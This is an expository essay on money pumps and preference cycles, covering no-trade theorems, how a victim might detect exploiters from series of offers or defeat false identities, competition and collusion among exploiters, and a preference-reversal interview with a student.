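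Rational people can accept some offers without contradicting the theorem. Neeman shows in *Common Beliefs and the Existence of Speculative Trade* that if traders have even very small doubts about each other's rationality, arbitrarily large volumes of trade become possible. Traders also often have honest reasons to want a deal. Glosten and Milgrom had to give their traders different needs for present and future money, because otherwise the dealer would set a spread so wide that nobody traded. A recipient who follows this reasoning looks for a reason other than better information for the other side to want the trade, such as a dean's need for another assistant professor.

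### Traders who don't maximise expected utility

An agent with a preference cycle doesn't maximise expected utility, so Milgrom and Stokey's no-trade theorem doesn't cover her. Dow, Werlang and Madrigal (1990), in *Preferences, common knowledge and speculative trade*, found that traders needn't dislike risk or agree on how to interpret the news, provided that they can write contracts for every contingency. But the no-trade result holds if and only if a state-additive utility function can represent their preferences, which means that each trader values a plan by adding up separate values for what it would give her in each possible state.

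Without this property, what someone wants in one state can depend on what she would have had in another. *The possibility of speculative trade between dynamically consistent agents* (Halevy 2004) gives an example. Alice and Bob hold an old contract and could replace it with a new one, and there are two possible states. Alice would most like the new terms in one state and the old terms in the other. If the terms must be the same in both, she prefers the old contract. Bob likes the new contract best, the old one second and a mixture of the two least. Beforehand, they would not both welcome any change.

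Then Alice alone learns which state is true. She still takes into account that she would have had the old terms in the other state, so switching now seems to her to give the mixture she wanted. She would reason the same way if she had learned of the other state. Bob knows this, so he can infer nothing from her proposal, and he agrees because he prefers the new contract. Alice has the better information, and she uses it to reach the contract she originally ranked lowest. Halevy notes that preferences like hers could allow a Dutch book.

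He shows that trade of this kind disappears if traders stick to their earlier rankings as they learn more, and if anyone who would accept a swap whichever of several facts they learned would also accept it before knowing which was true. Alice breaks the second condition. Galanis (2021), in *Speculative Trade and the Value of Public Information*, shows that a weaker condition of consistency over time is enough to rule out this trade for a broad class of preferences, and that trade becomes possible if even one trader violates it. Dickhaut, Lunawat and colleagues (2006), in *Decision Making and Trade Without Probabilities*, consider bidders who know only the range of possible payoffs and don't assign probabilities. In their model, trade can occur where expected utility theory predicts none, because refusing to bid is never better than bidding and sometimes worse.

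Some departures from expected utility remove the caution that would have stopped a bad bet. But this is only indirect evidence about the professor, because her preferences are not transitive. Halevy and Galanis both assume that each trader's preferences at any given moment are transitive, and an agent who ranks plans by adding up numbers automatically has transitive preferences.

### Knowing the good and knowing the victim

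An exploiter differs from an informed trader in knowing more about the victim rather than about the good. The professor may have read all three contracts and know every salary to the dollar. She wants each swap, and would want it just as much if the dean were honest. Contract C is worth just what she thought, even though the dean is willing to part with it. Guarantees, which Akerlof lists among the remedies for lemons, wouldn't help her, since every contract is exactly as the dean describes it.

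An exploiter can know nothing about the good being traded. *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade* (Hellman and Pintér, 2024) describes a money pump run by an outsider with no private information about the state of the world. In an example adapted from the paper's numbers, a bettor considers three possible states. Today she gives the first a 10% chance, the second no chance and the third 90%. If she learned that the third was false, she should become certain of the first, but she would instead give the first 90% and the second 10%.

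A bookmaker offers her a ticket that pays her $1 in the first state, costs her $9 in the second and is void in the third. Today she values it at ten cents, so she buys it for eight. Tomorrow she will learn whether the third state holds. If it does, the ticket will be void. If it doesn't, her expected gain and expected loss will both be 90 cents. Either way, the ticket will be worth nothing to her, so she will sell it back to him for a cent, and he will make seven cents. To do this he needs to know how her opinions will change, but not which state is true.

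The two kinds of knowledge also differ in how long they stay profitable. A dealer who loses to informed traders adjusts his prices until they can no longer profit from what they know. The professor was right about the contracts from the start, so she has no estimate to correct, and the fourth trade is as attractive to her as the first.

The acceptance rule still applies, because it makes no difference to the arithmetic why a bad counterparty costs her *L*. But the first offer gives her little help in estimating *q*. A dean who means to collect all three bribes opens by offering C for A and $20, and a dean who needs an assistant professor might ask for the same swap on the same terms. If the two are equally likely to make this offer, receiving it leaves *q* at the base rate. She gets real evidence only from the series of offers, for instance when he proposes to sell her back the contract she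 gave him an hour ago. (The first offer in the Upfront pump is suspicious in itself, but spotting it doesn't help her.)

*L* is also harder to determine, because the professor hasn't lost anything after the first trade and her later losses depend on how long she goes on. Whether she can safely accept a first offer therefore depends on how reliably she can stop. Suppose again that an honest trader is worth $5 to her and that a lap with an exploiter costs $60. If she would stop after one lap, she should deal with a stranger as long as the chance that he is an exploiter is below 5/65, or about 7.7%. If she would go on for seventeen laps and lose $1,020, the limit falls to about 0.5%. If she were certain to stop after the first trade, she could accept a first offer from anyone.

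She could also protect herself through prices, as the dealer does, without having to identify anyone. If she never pays more than $1 for a swap, even though she is willing to pay up to $25, a lap costs her only $3. But she would lose the trade with the honest dean who wants $20 for C.

### Gains and losses without a consistent ranking

The professor has difficulty using this rule because it compares *g* with *L*, and she can't give the three contracts numbers that fit her preferences. For a single swap, she can get round this by subtracting what she pays from the most she would pay. If each swap is worth $25 to her and costs $20, she gains $5 every time.

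Adding these gains up is misleading. Over a full cycle of trades they total $15, though she is back with contract A and has $60 less. If she kept her accounts this way, she would record her trades with the dean as profitable.

She can avoid the error by comparing what she has at the end with what she had at the beginning. After a full lap she holds A again, so she only has to compare A with A minus $60. To do this she needs to prefer more money to less when she holds the same contract, but she doesn't need to rank A, B and C. Anyone who can be money-pumped has such a preference about whatever she pays with, since otherwise the payments wouldn't be a loss to her. Money alone is therefore enough to measure *L*, at least over complete laps.

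The gain *g* is harder to set. Five dollars is fair for one honest swap that she never reverses. But suppose one honest dean swaps her A for C in January, another swaps her C for B in March, and a third swaps her B for A in May, each for $20. She has lost $60 without meeting an exploiter, and counting $5 for each trade would again make the loss look like a gain. If she expects to go round the cycle, she shouldn't count the swaps as gains. That makes *g* zero, so the limit is zero too, and she should refuse every paid swap among the three contracts, even from an honest person.

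## Recognising an exploiter from a series of offers

The professor may learn a good deal about the dean from a series of offers, though she learns almost nothing from one. If no one has told him which contracts she prefers, he has to find out by making offers, and she can watch him do it.

### Finding the cycle

Three options make three pairs, ten make 45 and a hundred make 4,950. An exploiter who starts without knowing the agent's preferences may have to test a large share of the pairs.

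If the victim strictly prefers one option in every pair, the exploiter needs to look only for cycles of three. Suppose she prefers A to B, B to C, C to D and D to A. She must also prefer either A or C to the other. If she prefers C, then A, B and C form a cycle. If she prefers A, then A, C and D form one. Repeating this step reduces any longer cycle to one with three options.

How long the search takes depends on how inconsistent she is. If she had settled each pair by tossing a coin, a quarter of all trios would form cycles, and he would find one after about a dozen questions on average. If instead she ranks a hundred options consistently except that she prefers the hundredth to the first, every cycle includes that pair, so he can't find a pump until he asks about it. If he takes the pairs in random order, he will reach it after about 2,475 questions on average. An agent can therefore make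 itself much harder to pump by removing most of its cycles, even if it can't remove them all.

Making real offers is also a slow way to learn someone's preferences. While the professor holds A, the dean can't find out how she ranks B against C. If she refuses C at $20, he can't tell whether she dislikes C or would pay only $15 for it. He can start with a high price and lower it until she accepts, but that takes several offers for each pair.

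### Learning from receipts

Someone with a record of a consumer's purchases can skip the test offers. In *Revealed preference with optimal transport*, Lanier, Polisson and Quah (2026) give an example with two goods. In the first period, one good costs $1 and the other $2, and a consumer buys one unit of the cheaper good and two of the more expensive one. In the second period, the prices are swapped, and she again buys one unit of the cheaper good and two of the more expensive one. She spends $5 each time, although the other period's basket would have cost her $4.

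A trader who has the first basket in stock can sell it to her for $5 and buy the second basket for $4. In the next period he sells her the second basket for $5 and buys the first one back for $4. He has made $2, his stock is unchanged, and she has bought exactly what she was going to buy anyway.

Patterns like this occur in real shopping. Echenique, Lee and Shum (2011), in *The Money Pump as a Measure of Revealed Preference Violations*, searched household food purchases for them and measured how much money a trader could have extracted. The data cover 494 households that shopped at four grocery stores in a Midwestern American city between 1991 and 1993. Of these, 396 made choices that no consistent ranking could explain, and comparing purchases two at a time found 395 of them. The extractable amounts were small, typically about 6% of food spending, or $12.80 on an average monthly bill of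 $213. They were larger for older, poorer and less educated households, which an exploiter could therefore target first.

A trader looking for exploitable cycles in these shopping records might not find many. Echenique and colleagues used shelf prices, but some shoppers had used coupons, and price errors of that size could account for every violation they found. Their test favours this conclusion, as they acknowledge, but even when they assumed errors a fifth as large, they could reject rational shopping for only about 5% of the violations. A trader who acts on a cycle that exists only in his data may be left with groceries he can't resell at a profit.

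The amount of calculation needed to find money pumps doesn't protect a household from exploitation. Twenty-six shopping periods, the number in this study, contain about 4 × 10²⁵ possible cycles. In a comment with the same title, Cherchye, De Rock and colleagues show that computing the mean or median size of a household's pumps is too hard to be practical with large datasets. But an exploiter needs only one profitable pump, not the average. Lanier and colleagues prove that the most a trader could extract in total equals another measure of inconsistency. Other economists had already shown how to compute that measure by linear programming, a routine technique.

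They also prove that a trader who knows only how often each set of prices occurs and how often she buys each basket can, in the long run, earn as much per period as one who predicts every purchase. To do so, he has to act as an intermediary between her and the shop, supplying whatever she wants and buying at the prices she would have paid.

### Making the cycle harder to learn

Against an exploiter who works from records, the victim can hide her preferences by paying cash and spreading her purchases over several shops. She has to conceal what she buys and how often, since the long-run result implies that hiding the dates isn't enough. Each trader she deals with still sees some of her purchases.

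She can slow an exploiter who relies on test offers by limiting how many offers she considers. At one offer a week, an exploiter would need most of a year to test 45 pairs and 95 years to test 4,950. The professor gains little from this, because her three contracts make only three pairs. The limit also has to cover all traders together, since several could share what they learn, so it delays honest traders too.

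Varying her responses only partly hides her preferences. If she refuses one in five of the swaps she would like, a single refusal proves little, but an acceptance still shows that she wants the swap, because she never accepts one she doesn't want. An exploiter who repeats each refused offer once will be misled about only one in 25 of the swaps she wants. She also loses a fifth of the swaps she would have made with honest traders. To make her acceptances misleading too, she would sometimes have to take a contract she likes less than her own.

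### Counting the offers that lead back

The professor can watch for offers that would move her back towards something she held earlier, such as an offer of a contract she has already given up. Suppose she initially thinks there is a 1% chance that the dean is an exploiter, and that an exploiter is ten times as likely as an honest dean to make such an offer.

A 1% chance is odds of 1 to 99, and each such offer multiplies the odds by ten. After one offer the odds are 10 to 99 (a chance of about 9%), after two they are 100 to 99 (about 50%), and after three they are 1,000 to 99 (about 91%).

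His first two offers, C for A and B for C, don't count as returning offers because she hasn't held C or B before, so she has paid $40 before he makes an offer that gives her any evidence. To estimate how much honest trade the rule prevents, suppose exploiters make a returning offer whenever they can and honest traders do so one time in ten. Out of 10,000 counterparties, 100 are exploiters and 9,900 are honest.

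| She refuses at | Chance that he is an exploiter | Paid to each exploiter | Contract she is left with | Honest traders refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First returning offer | 9% | $40 | B | 990 |
| Second returning offer | 50% | $60 | A | 99 |
| Third returning offer | 91% | $80 | C | About 10 |

If she refuses an honest trader, she loses little on the swap itself, because it would have completed a lap whoever offered it. She mainly loses the other business he would have brought her. If that business is worth $5, refusing at the first returning offer costs her $8,950 in total, made up of $4,950 in lost honest business and $4,000 in payments to exploiters. Refusing at the second costs about $6,500, and at the third about $8,050. On these figures, she should wait for the second returning offer before refusing.

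The base rate matters as much as the offers. If 30% of her counterparties were exploiters, a single returning offer would raise the chance to about 81%, since 3,000 exploiters and 700 honest traders out of 10,000 would make one. But at that rate she shouldn't have begun. She would pay an exploiter $40 before seeing any evidence, an expected loss of $12, for the sake of honest business with an expected value of $3.50. (The limit for accepting a single offer from a stranger gives the same answer.)

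Multiplying the odds by ten for each returning offer assumes that an honest trader's returning offers are independent of one another, and often they aren't. A car dealer who takes trade-ins will innocently offer customers their old cars back, and if he has done it once he will probably do it again. Suppose that after one returning offer, an honest trader has a 50% chance of making each further one. The second and third offers then each double the odds that the trader is an exploiter, instead of multiplying them by ten, and after all three the probability is about 29% rather than 91%.

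An exploiter can also use a longer cycle to delay the first offer of something his target has already held. If he leads her through ten options at $20 a swap, she pays $180 before he makes that offer. A cycle of three is the easiest to find but also the easiest for her to notice.

### One exploiter with many names

In 2009, commenters on the discussion forum LessWrong argued about this defence under Stuart Armstrong's post *Money pumping*. One thought that individuals are hardly ever pumped back to exactly where they started, "since people wise up fast". Another expected victims to say, "I'd catch on after a round or two and quit talking to you", and replied that a group of smart agents could take turns exploiting them over years.

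In the same thread, Armstrong maintained that he could pump someone with a preference cycle, but conceded that he could do so only if he were the only trader around, offered only the options in the cycle, and faced a victim who never changed her preferences after seeing what he was doing. He called these "restrictive conditions" and added that the fact that people generally escape implies that something more than their simple preferences is at work.

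One exploiter can pose as the group in the commenter's reply by using Sybil identities, which are many apparent traders controlled by one party. If the professor judges each dean only by his own dealings with her, one man can pass as three deans by calling himself Brown, Green and White in turn.

| Name | Offers | What she holds during these dealings |
|---|---|---|
| Brown | C for A, then B for C | A, C, B |
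| Green | A for B, then C for A | B, A, C |
| White | B for C, then A for B | C, B, A |

No contract appears twice in any row, so none of the three has made a returning offer. She still puts the chance that each is an exploiter at 1%, although she has gone round the cycle twice and paid $120. Any number of names can escape the rule by making two offers each. At that rate, 26 names are enough to take her round 17 times, which costs her $1,020.

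False names also hurt honest traders, because they raise the share of names that belong to exploiters. If one trader in a hundred is an exploiter and he registers 42 names while the others register one each, about 30% of the names in the market are his, which gives her reason to refuse any stranger.

Armstrong's post also describes a pump that the rule would miss even if the exploiter kept one name. Suppose a coin toss will give the victim B on heads and D on tails. She prefers a ticket that gives A on heads and C on tails, although she likes A no better than B and C no better than D, which violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. The exploiter sells her the ticket for a small fee and, after the toss, swaps her A for B or her C for D. She ends up with what she would have had anyway, minus the fee, but he has never offered her anything she held before. To notice the loss,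 she would have to work out what would have happened if she had done nothing.

### Making a new name expensive

Brown earns $40 before he has to become Green. If a new name cost him more than that, he would lose money on the scheme. In *The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms*, Friedman and Resnick (2001) studied the case where new names are free. In their model, players meet in random pairs each round and choose whether to cooperate or cheat. If both cooperate, each gets 1 point, and if both cheat, neither gets anything. If only one cheats, the cheat gets 2 points and the other player loses 1. Everyone can look up what each name has done before.

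If nobody can change names, everyone can cooperate with everyone except those who misbehaved in the previous round, and the threat of being excluded is enough to keep people honest. A cheat who can change names freely can come back as a newcomer, so trusting newcomers rewards cheating.

Cooperation can survive if newcomers owe dues, meaning that they cooperate with established players who cheat them just often enough that nobody gains by discarding a good name. If a tenth of the players are replaced each round, the average payoff falls from 1 point to about 0.95. Friedman and Resnick prove that, in a large population where people occasionally make mistakes, no stable arrangement gives an appreciably higher average payoff. Starting newcomers on small stakes wastes more than dues do, because nobody receives what the newcomer forgoes. Among people who traded cards for the game Magic online,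 the newcomer had to send his card first, with no guarantee of getting one back.

The professor could likewise charge every new dean $40 before considering his offers, but an honest dean who wants to make one swap for $20 wouldn't pay that. Friedman and Resnick find the same fault in entry fees generally. A fee high enough to deter rich cheats also keeps out honest people who are poor.

Their alternative is to let each person have only one name in a given market. The scheme uses encryption, but they explain it with carbon paper. A trader puts her chosen pseudonym in an envelope with carbon paper and signs the outside. An intermediary checks that she hasn't applied before and signs the sealed envelope, and the carbon paper copies his signature onto the letter inside. She can then prove that her pseudonym is her only one, and he doesn't know what it is. She could still cheat, but she would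 have to persuade other people to lend her their identities. Ford and Strauss, computer scientists at MIT, also blame disposable names rather than anonymity, and propose gatherings that people attend in person to collect one pseudonym each.

Verifying identities would prevent one man from trading as Brown, Green and White, though the rule of one identity per person is harder to apply to software. It wouldn't stop three real deans from sharing the contracts and the takings, a case closer to what the LessWrong commenter had in mind.

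A shared blacklist also works only if traders keep the same names. Feldman and Chuang, in *The Evolution of Cooperation under Cheap Pseudonyms*, use the term whitewashing for discarding a bad name to escape punishment. Friedman and Resnick cite a newspaper report about a woman whom an online eating-disorder group expelled for inventing her story. She then joined a group for survivors of sexual abuse, which also expelled her, and then another, where she said she was dying of AIDS. Because traders can shed a bad reputation by changing names, a list of traders with good records is more useful than a list of those with bad ones.

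But these remedies were designed for cheats whose victims know they have been cheated. The dean keeps every promise, and the professor would probably recommend him. He could trade for years under his own name with an excellent reputation, so dues would cost him little and nobody would think to blacklist him. The remedies help only after somebody has recognised the pump and told the others.

The professor can cap her total losses without recognising any exploiter. If she decides never to spend more than $100 on swapping these contracts, an exploiter with a thousand false names can't take more than that. The cap must apply to all traders together, because a limit of $40 per trader would let someone with 26 names take $1,040. The cap is crude, because exploiters may use it up, and then she has to refuse honest deans as well. If she renews it every year, she may lose $100 every year.

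### A record of her own trades

The professor missed the cycle because she kept separate records of her dealings with Brown, Green and White. In a single list of the contracts she has held, the cycle is obvious by the third offer. Similarly, one suggestion in the LessWrong thread was that the victim should check whether she is losing money overall, to one person or to a group.

Suppose she resolves never to pay twice for the same contract. She pays for C, for B and for the return to A, then refuses when Green offers her C again. She has lost $60 and can't lose more on these three contracts, however many traders approach her. But if the cycle had a hundred options, she could pay $2,000 for a hundred swaps before refusing one.

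This is no longer counterparty screening, because she would refuse C just as firmly if Green were honest. Her list would also have flagged three honest deans who happened to take her round the cycle between January and May. She needs neither a base rate nor an opinion of Green. She still prefers C to A, but she now refuses C whenever anyone asks her to pay for it, so in paid swaps she behaves like someone who ranks A first. Another comment in the thread made the general point that people who know about money pumps and want to avoid them have to act more like expected utility maximisers.

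## What theory predicts for a market full of exploiters

Brown, Green and White could each charge the professor $20 because they were the same man. Three independent deans who knew her preferences would have a reason to undercut one another, so she might be safer among many exploiters than with one. But traders who know more about the goods can drive honest traders out of a market, leaving her nobody worth dealing with. Economic models support each prediction.

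### Two deans bid for one professor

Suppose the professor accepts any fee up to $25 for a swap she wants, each swap costs a dean $2 in paperwork, and the deans don't care which contracts they end up with. A dean with no rivals charges $25 per swap, so a three-swap lap costs the professor $75 and earns the dean $69 after paperwork.

If a second dean has the same contracts, he can charge $24 and take all her business. The first can respond with $23, and they can keep undercutting each other until the fee reaches $2, below which they would lose money. She still goes round the cycle, but each lap now costs her $6, which covers the paperwork and leaves neither dean a profit. Anyone who swaps contracts with all customers for $2 protects her equally well, even without knowing about her cycle.

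Laibson and Yariv (2007), in *Safety in Markets*, proved a result of this kind for a whole economy. Their consumers' preferences may change from one period to the next, and the consumers may believe anything at all about how they will behave later. In competitive equilibrium, where everyone takes market prices as given and supply equals demand, no consumer makes a series of trades that leaves her with strictly less than she started with. (They call such a series a Dutch book, although it consists of trades rather than bets.)

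*Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (Laibson, 2018) illustrates the theorem with a consumer who has three units of food for day one, two for day two and one for day three. Her satisfaction from a day's food is the logarithm of the amount, and she always gives today's satisfaction twice the weight of any later day's. On day one, she therefore wants equal amounts for days two and three. On day two, she will want twice as much for that day as for day three, but she doesn't foresee this.

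| Food on days one, two and three | One arbitrageur | Competing arbitrageurs |
|---|---|---|
| At the start | 3, 2, 1 | 3, 2, 1 |
| After the trade on day one | 2.91, 1.46, 1.46 | 3, 1.5, 1.5 |
| After the trade on day two | 2.91, 1.84, 0.92 | 3, 2, 1 |

A single arbitrageur offers her just enough to make her accept. He keeps about 0.17 units on day one and 0.16 on day two, and she ends up with less food on all three days. When arbitrageurs compete, she can swap a unit of one day's food for a unit of another's. She changes her mind as before, but ends up with the food she had at the start.

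Her mistaken beliefs about herself don't matter here because, at fixed prices, every trade exchanges things of equal market value. Her holdings therefore can't lose value, so she can't end up with a smaller set, which would be worth less. Competition holds the arbitrageurs to those prices, since a rival would outbid anyone who offered her less. Correct beliefs would also have protected her. Laibson shows that a consumer who foresees her change of mind keeps 3, 2 and 1 even when she faces a single arbitrageur.

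### Where the theorem stops

According to Selden and Wei's *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency* (2015), the proof requires that consumers know present and future prices and that those prices stay fixed. It also requires time-separable preferences, meaning that a consumer values a plan by adding up separate values for each period. Laibson and Yariv give an example without time-separable preferences in which a money pump survives in a competitive market.

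The consumer in that example cares on day one only about her food on day three. On day two, she maximises ln(*c*₁ + *αc*₂ + *c*₃) + *c*₂, where *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are the amounts she eats on each day and *α* lies between 0 and 1. Suppose *α* is one half and food costs $1 a unit every day. If she eats nothing on day one and reaches day two with $1, she will spend it all that day. If she reaches day two with 50 cents instead, she will save it all for day three. So on day one she does best to throw 50 cents away. Spending it on food that day wouldn't help, because she would then spend the rest on day two. She loses half her money without meeting an exploiter, so screening can't help her.

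The theorem doesn't cover the professor either. Its consumers have consistent preferences at any given moment, whereas hers are always cyclic. Even for preferences that merely change over time, Gabrieli and Ghosal found cases in which markets can't clear if consumers foresee prices correctly, so there is no equilibrium for the theorem to describe. The bidding between the two deans still protects her, because it requires only that each of them wants her fee.

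In *Safety in Markets*, an earlier version of the work, Yariv and Laibson (2004) found that transaction costs make money pumps plausible again, but only for people with inaccurate beliefs about their own future behaviour. If each trade in the food example costs 0.05 units, the naive consumer pays 0.1 units to end up where she began. A consumer who foresaw the second trade wouldn't make the first. So competition can lower the price of each of the professor's laps without stopping them. At $6 a lap, she loses $1,020 after 170 laps, rather than after seventeen at $60.

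People can also do badly in a competitive market when nobody pumps them. Laibson changes the starting amounts of food to 2.5, 2 and 1.5. Trade at fair prices again brings the consumer to 3, 2 and 1. The total is the same, but on all three days she ranks this outcome below her starting amounts. Foresight doesn't save her this time, because on day one she knows that tomorrow she will move food from day three to day two, so she eats more now. She would be better off if nobody would trade with her, but screening out bad counterparties wouldn't help, since every trader she met gave her a fair price.

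### When rivals compete on the wrong thing

The professor benefits from the deans' bidding because she can see which fee is lower. Laibson also describes markets in which buyers misjudge each product by a random amount and firms profit from these errors. If the errors are uniformly distributed, and so have a fixed maximum size, the markup with a million firms is only a hundred-thousandth of the markup with ten. If they are normally distributed, the markup with a million firms is still about a third of the markup with ten.

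*Money Pumps in the Market* (Rubinstein and Spiegler, 2008) considers people who judge a lottery by looking at one earlier buyer, and buy if that person's experience was good. Suppose a ticket gains its owner $1 nine times in ten and loses $20 one time in ten. It loses $1.10 on average, but nine in ten people who ask will hear from a happy owner. If a rival sells a fair ticket that gains $3 one time in four and otherwise loses $1, only one in four people who ask about it will hear good news, so the fair seller loses customers to the exploiter.

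The consumers in Laibson and Yariv's model misjudge themselves but know what they are buying, so a better offer attracts them. But people who judge by a single case can prefer the worse offer, so competition may reward the seller with the most happy customers instead of the one with the best product. Rubinstein and Spiegler show that this kind of exploitation can occur in a market through speculative trade in an asset with no intrinsic value. Nora Szech models consumers who choose specialists by word of mouth. In one equilibrium, welfare falls towards zero as the number of firms grows.

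### How honest traders leave

The prediction that good counterparties disappear comes from models of informed traders. In the 0-or-100 market, where a share *m* of traders know the good's value, an uninformed customer pays half the spread, or 50*m*, to trade in either direction. Someone who gains 10 from trading, perhaps because she needs the cash, won't trade if 50*m* exceeds 10, which happens when more than 20% of traders are informed.

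When she leaves, *m* rises for everybody else. Suppose a market has 19 informed traders and 80 others, of whom twenty gain 9 from a trade, twenty gain 12, twenty gain 16 and twenty gain 24.

| Informed traders | Other traders | Informed share | Cost of trading | Who leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 19 | 80 | 19.2% | 9.60 | Those who gain 9 |
| 19 | 60 | 24.1% | 12.03 | Those who gain 12 |
| 19 | 40 | 32.2% | 16.10 | Those who gain 16 |
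| 19 | 20 | 48.7% | 24.36 | Those who gain 24 |

Only informed traders remain, so the dealer would have to sell at 100 and buy at 0, and trade stops. The informed traders lose too because they have nobody left to profit from. With 17 informed traders instead of 19, trading would have cost 8.76 and all 80 other traders would have stayed.

In a market this close to collapse, screening can be worth far more than the losses it directly prevents. A dealer who refused two of the 19 informed traders would keep all eighty honest customers. But he would have to screen accurately, because if he also turned away three honest traders by mistake, the cost would rise to 9.04 and those who gain 9 would still leave.

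### Buying expertise

A trader who fears better-informed counterparties can try to become better informed too. In *Financial Expertise as an Arms Race* (Glode, Green and Lowery, 2012), firms that trade with each other hire experts for this reason. We can apply their model to the 0-or-100 market by assuming that the good is worth 20 more to the buyer than to the seller. The buyer makes one take-it-or-leave-it offer. If neither firm knows anything about the value, the buyer offers 50 and keeps the whole gain of 20.

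Now suppose the seller has an expert whose forecast is right 60% of the time. She expects the good to be worth 60 after a favourable forecast and 40 after an unfavourable one. If the buyer offers 60, she always accepts and he gains 10 on average. If he offers 40, she accepts only after an unfavourable forecast. The good is then worth 60 to him, so he gains 20 half the time, which is also 10 on average. Glode and colleagues assume that he chooses the higher price in a tie. The expert has then earned the seller's firm 10, even though the seller accepts 60 whatever the forecast, because the buyer has to offer enough that she won't refuse after a favourable one.

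The buyer pays the higher price as long as

*e* ≤ *Δ*/(*v*ₕ − *v*ₗ),

where *e* is the expert's advantage over a coin toss, 2*Δ* is the total gain from trade, and *v*ₕ and *v*ₗ are the good's high and low values. Here the limit is 10/100, or ten percentage points. Above it, the buyer switches to the lower price, half the trades fail and the seller gains nothing. Firms therefore want to be expert, but not so expert that others stop making them good offers.

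If experts are cheap enough, every firm hires up to the limit and the advantages cancel out. A firm that is equally likely to make or receive the offer then expects 10 from each trade, the same as if nobody had hired experts, but it also has to pay their salaries.

Trades can fail when uncertainty jumps. If the good might now be worth 0 or 200, the limit falls to five percentage points, but the firms still have experts with an advantage of ten. To be sure of trading, the buyer would have to offer 120, which is all the good is worth to him on average. He offers 80 instead, and half the trades fail. Glode and colleagues prove that firms will still hire this many experts if such jumps are rare enough. They suggest the model helps to explain why financial firms suddenly stopped trading with one another during the financial crisis.

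Expertise is therefore an awkward substitute for screening, because a firm that learns more to protect itself gives others a reason to refuse to trade with it. Expertise can also draw effort away from useful work. In the model in *Compensating Financial Experts* (Glode and Lowery, 2016), firms employ bankers, who help create gains from trade, and traders, who win the firm a larger share of those gains. As a firm's counterparties hire more traders, its own bankers become less valuable to it.

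### Why both predictions can be right

Competition pushes prices down to cost, and the two kinds of knowledge affect cost differently. A dean who knows the professor's cycle can charge her more than the $2 that each swap costs him, which leaves room for a rival to undercut him. Measured arbitrage profits give some idea of how much real rivals undercut each other. The 50*m* that a dealer charges, however, only covers his losses to informed traders, so another dealer would lose money by undercutting him.

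A larger number of informed traders would bring the price to the contract's true value sooner, but nobody compensates the customers who paid the wider spread before then. Exploiters who know only about the professor don't widen the spread, because they have no advantage over the dealer. The professor might therefore lose almost nothing to her preference cycle while regularly overpaying for contracts.

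### Personalised offers, lock-in and collusion

Laibson compares two buyers who overvalue apples. One thinks that any apple will save his life, and he pays the ordinary price because competing sellers charge everyone the same. The other thinks that only apples from a particular farm will save him, and the farmer, who knows this, can charge him a very high price.

Personalised offers break the assumption that everyone trades at the same known prices. They needn't hurt the professor if two deans both know that she would pay $25, since each can still undercut the other. They hurt her if one dean can make an offer that no rival can see or match, or if she can't compare the offers she gets. Laibson cites research by Ru and Schoar on mailed credit-card offers, which found that issuers targeted less educated customers with lower introductory interest rates but much higher fees for paying late or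 exceeding the limit.

Competition produces low opening prices of this kind when customers are locked in. Suppose that only the dean who makes the first swap with a customer can make the next two. He will charge her $25 for each and make a profit of $46, so rival deans will bid for the chance to make the first swap. If every customer stayed for the full lap, the deans would pay her $44 to begin. She would then pay $50 for the other two swaps, so the lap would cost her only $6.

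But suppose half the customers take the first swap and leave. The deans then expect only $23 from the later swaps, so they pay each customer $21 to begin. A customer who stays loses $29 over the lap, while one who leaves keeps the $21 and the contract she wanted. The deans still make no profit, because competition forces them to pass the money lost by customers who stay on to those who leave.

Laibson uses a model he developed with Xavier Gabaix to describe banks that work this way. The banks sell accounts below cost and recover the money through fees that naive customers don't foresee. An honest bank gains nothing by exposing the fees, because a customer who learns about them prefers to keep the cheap account and avoid the fees.

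Collusion stops the deans from undercutting each other. If two deans agree to charge $25 and share the business equally, each earns $34.50 a lap. A dean who breaks the agreement by charging slightly less earns nearly $69 on that lap, but nothing afterwards if the other then cuts his fee to $2. Keeping the agreement pays if there is at least an even chance after each lap that the professor will go round again, so collusion is easier when the victim never learns. With ten deans the chance has to be at least 90%, so a large group finds it harder to collude.

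Colluding traders may also be able to move prices, which the theorem assumes are fixed. The investment firm Elm Wealth gives an example in which two cooperating traders, Ping and Pong, trade with Mr. X, who expects past returns to continue. After one round, the price of the asset is back where it started, but Mr. X's $200 has become $198.85. After a thousand rounds, Ping and Pong have 99.7% of his money.

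Whether the professor should screen depends on these conditions. Suppose again that one counterparty in a hundred is an exploiter, and that her screen catches three in four exploiters but costs her about $10 in lost honest trade per hundred counterparties. If competition limits an exploiter to $6, the screen saves her only $4.50, so she is better off without it. If the exploiters collude and take $75 each, it saves her about $56, provided that the honest traders are outside the agreement. With lock-in, she has to screen before the first swap, when an exploitative dean who pays her $21 to begin looks more generous than an honest one who charges her $2.

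Screening is useless once the honest traders have left. Every remaining offer in the 0-or-100 market comes from an informed trader, so even a perfect screen would leave her with no offers to accept.

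## Experiments with people and with AI agents

Researchers can bring out preference cycles in ordinary people with a pair of bets. One bet will probably win a modest sum, and the other offers a smaller chance of a larger sum. Many people choose the safer bet over the riskier one, yet put a higher price on the riskier bet when they value each separately. The psychologists Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic first reported this conflict, known as preference reversal, in 1971.

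An interview transcript from Lichtenstein and Slovic shows the conflict in a student who had just compared and priced these two bets three times:

| Bet | Possible results | Average result | His three prices |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 11 chances in 36 of winning 1,600 points, otherwise lose 150 | 385 | 500, 650, 550 |
| B | 35 chances in 36 of winning 400 points, otherwise lose 100 | 386 | 400, 400, 400 |

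He chose B every time. Going by his last prices, he should prefer A to 500 points and 500 points to B. But he prefers B to A, so his preferences form a cycle.

### A lap for 149 points

Lichtenstein told the student that she would try a money pump on him. She sold him A for 550 points, swapped it for B, and then offered him 401 points for B. "I'm losing money," he said after the swap, but he agreed to the last trade. By then he was right to accept, since he valued B at 400. The professor is in the same position when the dean offers to sell her back contract A. After losing 149 points over the three trades, the student laughed and asked how many times they would go through this.

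The interviewee noticed the pump within one cycle of trades and never refused a trade. But the points were imaginary, and he was playing along with an interviewer who had told him what she was doing. He might have behaved differently with a stranger and his own money.

He was also reluctant to make his preferences consistent. Lichtenstein pointed out that he could escape by lowering his price for A to 399 or less. He replied that this would be "just to make myself look rational", because he wouldn't really part with A for 399 points, and he couldn't honestly say he would be happier playing A than B. He thought he might change something, but would need more time to decide what.

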